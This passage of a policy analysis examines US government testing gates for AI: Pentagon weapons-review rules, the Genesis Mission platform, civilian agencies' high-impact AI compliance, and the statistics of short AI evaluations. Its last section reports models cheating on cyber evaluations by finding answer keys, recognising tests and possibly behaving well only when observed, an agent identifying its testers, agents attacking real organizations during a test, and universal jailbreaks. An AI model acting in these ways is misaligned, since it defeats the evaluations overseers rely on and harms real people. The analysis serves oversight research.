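However, the directive applies only to certain weapons. Maven recommends targets and people approve the strikes, so it does not need the senior review, although its errors could be just as deadly. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the larger problem is disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions and keep the rest. If officials can't agree on a definition, a program office can describe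 its system in whatever way avoids the review, much as it can choose which technologies to call critical.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument in Washington before the September 3 deadline. The Pentagon had not published a new version by early December. In this case, the delay keeps the safety gate in place, because the 2023 rules apply until someone signs new ones.

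A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he worried a rapid rewrite would endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Trump's memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, not for either of these changes. A careful rewrite could fix the definitions that Tan criticizes.

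The memorandum has more on testing than its critics allow. Kane and Chaudhry write that it makes AI assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to do the work or directing money to it. They are right about the money, but Trump did tell the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard test methods for AI within 120 days, by October 3. He also asked for a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress pays for it. He did not specify who must apply the methods or whether a model that fails can still enter service. Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum requires the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month, but the published text has no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's January memo.

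One clause on suppliers could become a useful testing gate. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's "knowledge and approval". Trump's main aim was to stop companies from switching systems off, and the Pentagon had recently been in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. But if a supplier needs approval to replace a model, the Pentagon could ask for test results before approving the change.

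AI companies' own limits on how their models are used will matter less. Hegseth's memo requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" and gives preference to models without usage policies that restrict lawful military applications. Supporters say that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the military fights. But if the Pentagon removes a company's restrictions, it also has to find out for itself where the model is unreliable.

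The rules for waivers differ a great deal.

| Requirement | Who may waive it | Grounds | Time limit on the waiver | Who is told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live-fire test of a weapon | Secretary of defense | Testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical | None, but the secretary must act early in the program | Congress |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | None fixed, but the notice must give the expected duration | Congress, within 30 days |
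| Ending contracts with a company that repeatedly breaks Trump's AI policy | Head of the agency | The relationship is necessary for national security | One year | Two White House advisers, within 30 days |
| Non-statutory rule that slows AI | Barrier Removal Board | None stated | None stated | None stated |

An agency must give a written explanation to keep a disfavored supplier, but the January memo does not require one for skipping a test.

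Congress added the notice rule for autonomous weapons, though the review gate itself is still only policy. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days about any waiver issued under Directive 3000.09, and include the reasons and a description of the weapon. The rule may have two gaps. The Barrier Removal Board might argue that it waives rules under its own authority, not under the directive. And if a new version of the directive exempts a weapon from review, there is no waiver to report. An older law partly covers the second gap, since it requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive.

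### Testing rules for other AI systems

DOT&E issued a manual in December 2024 on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It gives testers a common method, but it is policy, so the board could waive it. It is also mainly useful for programs that DOT&E oversees, and DOT&E now oversees fewer of them.

The fiscal 2026 defense act requires AI cybersecurity frameworks, teams from across the department to assess AI models, and "sandbox" environments where staff can try AI safely, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for program managers. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that both the House and Senate versions of the act had called for such assessment teams.

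The act gives the assessment team until June 2027 to write a common framework. The Pentagon set its 30-day target for new models in January 2026, so it could deploy new models for more than a year before the framework exists. Even then, the framework would be only part of a gate, because these provisions, unlike the operational-testing law for weapons, do not bar the Pentagon from using a model that nobody has assessed.

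A future act could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its version of the fiscal 2027 act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), and the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. That may make lawmakers more willing to turn policy gates into law. The easiest rules to write into law are those the Pentagon already claims to follow, such as testing an AI system before it helps choose targets, because officials would find it awkward to oppose them.

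### Golden Dome

Golden Dome combines these changes with a deadline promised by the president. In May 2025, Trump said the missile shield would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. The plan includes weapons in space that would hit missiles soon after launch. The system would have to combine data from many sensors within minutes, and its builders will probably use AI to do this.

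The operational-testing law offers limited protection here, because Golden Dome's managers could avoid a full-rate production decision, as George W. Bush's missile defense program did. DOT&E would still have to report on any parts that entered operational use, but it lost its missile defense directorate in the 2025 reorganization. Its new space and strategic unit, which covers Golden Dome and other programs, had nine posts in January 2026. Lawmakers were already worried about oversight of Golden Dome when Hegseth announced the cuts, which Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called "reckless and damaging."

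Staff numbers are not enough to judge how well DOT&E will test the system. The space unit regained six of the eleven posts it lost, which suggests that the office gave this work some priority. Trump's testers also have one advantage over Bush's, because the Missile Defense Agency has since built more targets and test sites and has hit an intercontinental-range target. But the weapons in space are new, and tests against several missiles at once would be expensive and slow to arrange.

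Congress has the stronger tool, its annual vote on funding. The administration requested $9.4 billion for Golden Dome as one-time mandatory spending, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moved it into the regular annual budget. The committee's stated aim was predictable funding, but the change would also let lawmakers vote on the money each year and attach conditions to it, as they did with the Sergeant York.

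## How did civilian agencies meet their AI deadlines?

In 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies 12 months, until April 3, 2026, to test their riskiest AI systems. An agency that missed the deadline was supposed to stop using the untested systems rather than skip the tests. That November President Trump set a deadline for a product rather than a safeguard, giving the Energy Department 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to demonstrate an AI platform for science.

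### The order behind the Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363. The mission's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which would link the Energy Department's supercomputers, data and robotic laboratories with AI models. A scientist could ask a question, and AI agents would run simulations, read the results and suggest the next experiment. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) sets a series of deadlines for the energy secretary.

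| Due | Task |
| --- | --- |
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science challenges |
| February 22 | Identify the computers and networks available |
| March 24 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add outside data securely |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and the standards they need |
| August 21 | "Seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability (IOC) for at least one challenge |
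| November 24 | Report to the president |

The August deadline is lenient. The secretary only has to "seek" to meet it with whatever money is available, and for only one challenge, though the department's first list had 26. Trump also let the department define "initial operating capability" (IOC) itself, much as the armed services do for their own weapons.

The security requirements are stricter. The secretary must run the platform under classification rules and federal cybersecurity standards, impose "uniform and stringent" controls on outsiders who use its data and models, and vet those users carefully. These rules screen people and networks, but no clause requires anyone to check whether a model gives correct answers, or whether an agent stays within its instructions, before the demonstration or before outside scientists get access. The July review of robotic laboratories comes closest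 to such a check, because it had to cover technical and operational standards.

Section 6 of the order, "Evaluation and Reporting", requires only an annual report. The secretary must describe the platform's status and capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships, but has no specific duty to describe errors or failures. The first report was due 95 days after the IOC date, too late to influence the demonstration. The report goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget office, whereas DOT&E's weapons reports also go to Congress.

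For much of science this may not matter much. If a model wrongly predicts that an alloy will be strong, someone makes and tests the alloy and loses a few weeks. The risk is higher where a correct answer is dangerous. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) uses biology as its example, because AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to enhance a dangerous pathogen. The government was still revising its rules for such research when Trump signed the order. The paper also notes that the order left open who could use the platform and how the department would vet them. Testing what a model will help a stranger do might help with this problem, while testing its accuracy would do little.

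### From hackathons to a video

Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, told a House committee in December 2025 that he saw one failure mode, "that we don't move fast enough". FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reports that lawmakers asked him about the dangers of unrestricted AI agents and of rivals copying the models. Gil promised to do a great deal to protect the work, but said the country's success depended on its ability to "execute and run faster".

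He planned to deliver in stages. In January he promised "platform instantiations" throughout the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*, and in February he was preparing a minimum viable product. GAO recommends this approach for weapons, and it makes sense for software, which is much cheaper to correct after release than a bomber.

The department also tested the platform with real users before showing it to the public. The Department of Energy's *ModCon Confab26* (2026) describes three hackathons. In January, five research teams stress-tested the sign-on system, the data catalog and access to computers, and found gaps in access control and in the interfaces between programs. In February, 10 or 11 teams tried the whole sequence, from finding data to registering a finished model. More than 180 people came to the April event, which covered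 AI agents and evaluation and included six live demonstrations at the department's computing centers and laboratories.

These tests were useful, and the January event found faults while few people depended on the system, as a good early test should. But the department's summary gives no pass mark and does not report how the models scored in April's evaluation work. The organizers recorded "readiness signals" for each team in February, which could have become a gate if a team or model had needed a certain result to continue.

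Two organizations claimed early progress toward the August date. In April 2026, the contractor Accenture Federal Services (2026) announced a six-month sprint on critical minerals and called it a decisive step toward the mission's IOC. It expected scientists to be using the system by early summer, but a six-month sprint starting in April would end in October, after the deadline.

In June the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, made a stronger claim, calling a new test vehicle the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" in *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation* (2026). Engineers designed Aires Tide with AI and two supercomputers, built it with 3D printing, and twice dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah. The agency said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce than with traditional manufacturing.

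The drops tested the vehicle, and they provide some evidence that the design tools work, because a badly designed vehicle would probably have failed. But two successes can't show how often the tools go wrong. By the formula used for the truck's missions, two successful tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. The announcement also doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, which can make a single prototype cheaper without any AI.

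The Department of Energy publicly demonstrated the Genesis Mission platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, 30 days before the deadline. The department's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) allotted 15 minutes for it. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today," and then showed a video. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the demonstration followed several delays and false starts, and some people in the audience were a little disappointed that it was a recording.

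The video showed a single sign-on for people from any partner institution and a "Model Access Gateway" where they can choose among AI models. In the video's words, "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." Users could also access simulation agents and laboratory datasets and connect their own tools. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told FedScoop that the sign-on had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one, which is plausible because each laboratory has its own accounts and security rules.

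A recording is weaker evidence than a live run because its makers can leave out failed attempts. But the department had held live demonstrations for its own teams in April, so it probably chose video for presentation reasons, not to hide a platform that didn't work.

### Did the platform reach initial operating capability?

The Energy Department doesn't seem to have publicly declared initial operating capability (IOC), either at the summit or by early December. It announced the July event as a summit and a set of awards, without calling the platform an IOC or defining the term. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page updated on September 18, four weeks after the deadline, still described the mission as "building a complex integrated platform". This is weak evidence that the department missed the date, because websites often lag behind events and a platform can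 be in use while engineers extend it.

The Energy Department met the order a month early if the order is read generously, since the secretary had only to seek to demonstrate the platform for one challenge. Research teams had tried it at three hackathons, and the department had shown its main functions on video. We can't tell whether the platform met a stricter standard, because the department never published a measure to compare it with. For the B-1B, Strategic Air Command at least specified fifteen aircraft and the support to keep them on alert. The Energy Department could have required, for example, that ten outside teams finish a piece of work on one challenge and that independent scientists reproduce most of the results.

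One advantage of the loose wording was that a modest demonstration would meet the deadline, so the department had no strong reason to hide a fault or rush a test. But the announcement would have looked much the same whether or not the models were reliable.

Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the mission had become more tangible by November. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing old datasets for AI still required a "huge amount of effort" and that money limited the mission's impact. More than 450 people attended another hackathon in the autumn, and the Department of Energy said it produced "a strong starting point" for moving their work onto the platform. That suggests that many teams had access to the platform but had not yet done much with it.

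The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the mission's anniversary on November 24, opens by listing 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and a new supercomputer. These figures measure the size of the effort. It is harder to tell whether the mission has made anyone's science more accurate or faster, and most of the projects were only a few months old.

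### Access for 278 teams

Decisions about access matter more than the demonstration because outside teams can act on the models' output. On the day of the summit, the department announced 278 awards and promised the winners access to the platform, including its AI agents, models and supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) attributes the selections to "a rigorous merit review process". Reviewers judged whether the proposed research was worthwhile, and the department still had to negotiate each award. The announcement mentions no test that the platform or its models had to pass before the winners got access.

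Security may have had more attention. Gil said in February that red-teaming had been part of the work "from day one", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). His teams used AI to attack their own systems and to defend them, then improved the defenses. Such tests find holes that an intruder could use, but they would not show that a model makes up a chemical property, or that an agent with valid permission uses a month's computer time on the wrong simulation.

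The early trials were also small compared with what followed. Sixteen seed teams helped set the platform's requirements. Even if all 16 had used it without a serious failure, by the same formula as before, up to 17 percent of similar teams could still run into one, or about 47 of the 278. The new teams are also not very similar to the seed teams. Universities, companies and nonprofits lead 191 of them, and many of their researchers will know the department's computers less well than laboratory staff do. Most of the awards are for small first-phase projects, which limits the damage from a fault, and the department added most of its larger teams later.

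People inside the mission had ideas for what might be a better gate. Slides that Argonne National Laboratory (2026) hosted for a July training course listed recommendations from a working meeting on Genesis agents. The first was that agents should "earn autonomy", with tighter controls as the stakes rise.

| Level | Example | Minimum controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Searching the literature, exploring data | Logging, a cost cap, a list of permitted tools |
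| 2 | A series of simulations with an uncertain path | Review of the plan, checkpoints, approval of costly steps |
| 3 | A repeated, validated workflow | Fixed versions, regression tests, signed outputs |
| 4 | Running laboratory instruments or other physical systems | Fixed protocols, minimal permissions, independent monitoring, a kill switch |

The slides recommend raising an agent's level only when records and evaluations support it. They also recommend that evaluators judge how an agent reached its answer, including whether it had permission to use the data and whether it hid a changed assumption after a crash. The level 3 controls address new model versions with a regression test, which compares the new version with the old one on the same tasks.

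Teams could ignore this advice, and the working group had no power to keep an agent off an instrument. The Model Access Gateway gives the department a convenient way to make the advice a rule. If every team reaches its models through the gateway, the department could test each new model once before listing it, and 278 teams would not have to repeat the work.

Congress could also require that by attaching a testing condition to the department's Genesis money. In late November, the department was running on the previous year's funding, and both chambers had rejected a White House request to set aside $1.2 billion for its AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators had proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis work, and Gil was visiting lawmakers to ask for more.

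### Test it or switch it off

Most Genesis research falls outside the budget office's safeguard rule, which exempts AI for basic and applied research unless the purpose is to develop an AI application for an agency's own use. The rule covers AI that agencies use in their ordinary work, for example to read medical scans or check identities.

The Biden administration's Memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, gave agencies until December 2024 to adopt minimum safety practices. On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept many of the practices but gave agencies another 365 days, which moved the deadline 16 months, to April 2026.

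The rule covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to benefits or jobs, health, safety or critical infrastructure. Before deploying such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use, assess the likely effects, and have someone sign to accept the risk. After deployment, it must monitor the system, train the operators, keep humans in charge, collect feedback, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. If the agency can't document all this by the deadline, it must "safely discontinue" using the system.

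That default is much stricter than anything in the Genesis order. It also makes delay a problem for the people who want the system, as the shock trial did for the Navy when it wanted to deploy the Gerald R. Ford.

The tests can be weak. The budget office set no pass mark, perhaps because one number could not fit both a benefits system and a scanner. If an agency can't see inside a commercial model, it may query the model and observe its answers, or send test data to the supplier and accept the results. The supplier has an obvious interest in those results. The memo does require a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. That reviewer can comment but, unlike the Navy's engineers outside the submarine program office, can't refuse approval.

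An agency can also keep using a system without following the practices. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons for a waiver in writing, tell the budget office within 30 days, renew the waiver every year and publish a summary. The order that created the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board does not give the board any such duties.

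However, the budget office also expects chief AI officers to "champion their agency's AI goals", and an officer who wants more AI in use is a poor gatekeeper, even if the paperwork is good.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

FedScoop reporters did the most useful check, published as *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready.* They contacted 28 agencies after the April 3 deadline and compared the replies with the agencies' published lists of AI uses.

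| Agency | High-impact uses | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Reported compliance for all 90 and withdrew four others |
| Labor | 1 | Reported compliance and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Said guardrails were in place, but its list showed the independent review unfinished |
| State | 2 | Met some requirements, listed no appeal process, and retired a third use |
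| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement, and reclassified another use |
| Energy | 2 deployed | Reclassified both |
| General Services Administration | Not stated | Published a list without risk levels and ended no uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Not updated | Published no updated list and did not reply |

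The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses.

The Department of Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the deadline had some effect. Its systems include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed cancer could be fatal. It filled in nine compliance entries for each of 90 high-impact systems and moved four systems to retirement or back to pre-deployment. If those four are not among the 90, it withdrew about 4 percent of the high-impact systems it had been using. That share may be low because most of the systems were in good order or because the entries were easy to fill in. Each entry records only the agency's claim that it did a test, so outsiders can't use it to judge the test.

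Stopping a system can also harm people. If a colonoscopy tool finds growths that doctors miss, and the hospital turns it off because nobody has written an appeal procedure, patients may be worse off. Under the waiver rule, a chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would make people less safe overall.

NASA's public list let outsiders check the agency's statement about its safeguards. A spokesperson told FedScoop that NASA's only high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but the list showed that the system's monitoring plan was still in progress and its independent review was incomplete. The State Department's list similarly showed no established appeal process for its two remaining systems.

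The Department of Homeland Security published nothing new, although its AI raises some of the hardest questions. Its agents use Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by matching a photograph against a database, and its staff use AI to help search mobile phones and sort tips. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected that excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year. The public could not tell whether the department had skipped the tests, and Mobile Fortify stayed in use.

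Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024, so lack of time is a weak explanation for most of the gaps. A better one may be that agencies could keep using a system without anyone outside the agency approving it. The budget office can ask for the records in its periodic reviews, but the memo specifies no penalty for agencies that keep using a system without them. In the same memo, the office told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks".

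### When a system stops being high-impact

The Energy Department's two deployed high-impact systems, both at Oak Ridge, were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio, a tool for building similar assistants. In April 2026 the department reclassified both as "not high-impact", and the minimum practices no longer applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI system for managing records.

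These decisions may well be correct. Someone who uses Copilot to shorten an email is not deciding anyone's rights, and a cautious official may have put both tools in the stricter category at first. The budget office's definition of high-impact AI includes effects on sensitive or classified information, which could explain the first label at a national laboratory. The office's definition of an AI system also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, and the Energy Department could argue that Copilot is close to that.

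A single label does not fit a general-purpose assistant well. The same Copilot account can shorten an email and rank job applicants, and ranking applicants would probably be high-impact under the definition. With Copilot Studio, staff can build an assistant for almost any job. An agency that labels the tool harmless once may never review later uses. The memo asks agencies to classify each use, so the fault lies more in how agencies fill in their lists than in the rule.

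Reclassifying is also easier than getting a waiver. For the kinds of AI that the budget office presumes to be high-impact, an official must explain in writing to the chief AI officer why a particular use is not. The agency then publishes a summary, and the budget office sees the full explanation only if it asks. The official does not have to show that a test is impossible or dangerous, or renew the decision each year. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time but has little reason to take on the extra work.

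FedScoop found only one waiver in its check. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos that searches documents for lessons from past work. It didn't need the waiver, because it had already classed the tool as not high-impact. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. They may not, as long as agencies can avoid the same requirements with less effort by reclassifying a tool as not high-impact.

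A program office that leaves a weak technology off its list of critical technologies uses a similar method. In both cases the gate stays strict but no longer applies to the system. A simple check would be whether the system's use changed along with its label. If an agency relabels a records system between March and May but still uses it for the same work, it should be able to explain why its first judgment was wrong.

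### Elsa

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an AI assistant that helps staff read, write and summarize documents, on June 2, 2025. Commissioner Marty Makary had set June 30 as the date for using AI across the agency, and he presented the launch as ahead of schedule. It came two months after the budget office issued M-25-21 and ten months before agencies had to comply with the memo's safeguard.

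In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies. A made-up study could do serious harm if a reviewer relied on it when judging whether a drug was safe. Looking up every citation would prevent most of that harm, but it would use up some of the time the tool should save. Staff could choose whether to use Elsa, which made it easier to avoid the tool for safety judgments.

Elsa's status under the memo depends on how staff use it. Its summaries are probably not the principal basis for a decision if reviewers check them against the originals, but they might be if reviewers read them instead of the originals. The FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, was among the five departments that had published no updated list when FedScoop checked in April 2026.

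## How much can an AI evaluation establish in thirty days?

The White House budget office set no pass mark for civilian agencies' AI tests, and the Pentagon's target for new models leaves about a month for testing. In that time, a well-prepared team can find out whether a model has a dangerous ability that shows up often. It can also compare the model with its predecessor on tasks it already has tests for. The team can't rule out rare failures, and it has little time to investigate unexpected results.

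### What the steps take

An evaluation usually has eight steps. Evaluators agree with the developer on the questions (scoping), get access to the model, and build tests. They then try to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation) with better prompts, better tools and more computing time, because a model that fails in a poor setup may succeed in a good one. Red-teamers try to make the model fail or do harm, and analysts read the records and decide what the results mean. The developer fixes the faults, and the evaluators test again.

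Building the tests can be the longest part of an AI evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied more than 30 frontier AI systems in about two years. It measures hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Experts spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's model broke into the network in five hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run, using about $50 of computing.

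Work by outside evaluators at AI companies has taken from three weeks to four months:

- One staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. It published the report on May 19, nine weeks after the assessment closed.
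- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work by another nonprofit. It announced the agreement on November 13, 2026, for a start in early December, so the preparations alone took about three weeks.
- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) plans for six people to spend four months at OpenAI on four questions about whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

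These projects examined how companies train and monitor their models, which is a bigger job than testing an office assistant. But they suggest that a month is a short time to answer a question nobody has prepared for.

A hurried evaluation will also probably underestimate what a model can do, so a dangerous model may look safe. In April 2025, METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. AISI has since found that raising the usual limits on computing time changes how capable a model appears to be.

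Analysis takes time even when the tests are quick. In a July 2026 cyber test, agents that AISI was evaluating acted against real people and organizations. The institute published its investigation of the cause on October 23. Repairs also took months, and on October 1 the institute still had work left to do on the security of its test environment. Developers also want time for fixes. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors call for a chance to correct faults before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

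Many of these steps can overlap, or happen before the model arrives.

| Step | What can run early, in parallel or automatically | What still takes calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | One standing agreement can cover many models | Agreeing on new questions |
| Access | Clearances and equipment, before the model arrives | Connecting the new model |
| Building tests | All tests for known risks, before the model arrives | Tests for a new kind of risk |
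| Elicitation | Many setups at once | Ideas that depend on earlier results |
| Red-teaming | Automated attacks, and several teams on different risks | Inventing new kinds of attack |
| Analysis | Software can sort records and flag odd ones | People checking what it flags |
| Fixes | Little, unless the fault is familiar | New safeguards or more training |
| Retest | Nearly all of it, if the tests are the same | Checking that the fix broke nothing else |

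Different teams can already run evaluations at the same time. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of several risks, including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. AISI has released software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and tools that help analysts read an agent's records.

Suppose a team has its agreement, clearances and tests ready before the model arrives. It spends three days connecting the model, ten on elicitation and red-teaming in parallel, two on final runs and five on analysis. That leaves ten days for a fix and a retest. A change to the model's instructions might fit in that time, but more training probably won't. If a fault needs more training, the team would probably have to report it unfixed on day 30 or ask for more time.

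### What a clean result proves

The earlier limits on the truck's failure rate used 95 percent confidence. For any confidence level *C*, a clean run of *n* independent trials shows that the failure rate is below

1 − (1 − *C*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If the true failure rate were above this limit, *n* tests with no failures would have a probability below 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The table applies it to a platform with a million users who each ask one question a day, which is smaller than the Pentagon's GenAI.mil.

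| Clean trials | Failure rate is below about | Failures a day could be as many as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. One failure among the 30,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

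For short questions, 30,000 trials are practical. If a person needs one minute to check each answer, checking them all takes 500 hours, about a month's work for three people. Checking three million answers in a month would take about 300 people. An AI grader could check the answers instead, but the team would first have to measure how many failures it misses.

Long tasks cost more. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost $50. At that price, 300 runs on Zero Energy would cost $15,000 and 30,000 runs would cost $1.5 million, and slower runs would cost more. If the team has 50 copies of the network, it can do the 300 runs in about a day and a half.

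Showing that a model can do something dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). By the same formula, its success rate on that network is above 78 percent. Even one success would have shown that the attack was possible. A month of testing is therefore much better at finding a common danger than at ruling out a rare one.

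### Why real trials prove less

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios that the team ran 30 times each. A model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, so the repeats add little. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With *m* trials in each group and a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, the trials are worth about as much as

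*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 19, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 14 percent. A clean run also gives the team no way to estimate *ρ*, since there are no failures to show a pattern. It has to assume a value, and a team with a deadline has a reason to assume a low one.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose the 300 clean trials cover the kinds of questions that make up 98 percent of use, and nobody tested the other 2 percent, perhaps long scanned documents or questions in Korean. The model could fail on all of those, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 3 percent, and more trials on ordinary questions cannot bring it below 2 percent.

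An average failure rate means very little against an attacker, who looks for one input that gets past the safeguards and then reuses or shares it. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for finding "universal" jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. The technique worked on the best-defended systems. A test with 30,000 ordinary questions would not reveal such an input.

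Models can also recognize a test. AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment, and despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organization was testing it, inferred who one of the operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often. The attack rate alone can't show whether they had become safer or had learned to behave well under observation. Trials without failures put an upper limit on a model's failure rate in use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in the test.

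Cheating also distorts results, and AISI found it in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer key scores well without having the skill, which is one reason people have to read the records and not just the scores.

### How quickly results go out of date

An Army truck is much the same a year after its test, apart from wear, but an AI supplier can replace its product overnight, giving every user the new version and any flaws in it. A software fix can also reach everyone at once, whereas the Air Force had to repair its B-1Bs one at a time.

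Even a small update can change a model's abilities. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the model had improved, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favor about 18 percent of the time. But the later version also solved a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, so a real improvement is likely.

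Larger model updates make a change in capability easier to establish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same hacking challenges. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" tier.

AISI's record shows how quickly a whole set of tests can become outdated. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network that had been through a security design review and had no way in left on purpose. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected it to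 hold "for a lot longer". On December 1, less than eight months after the first success on the weaker network, AISI announced that both Astra models had beaten Zero Energy in every completed run.

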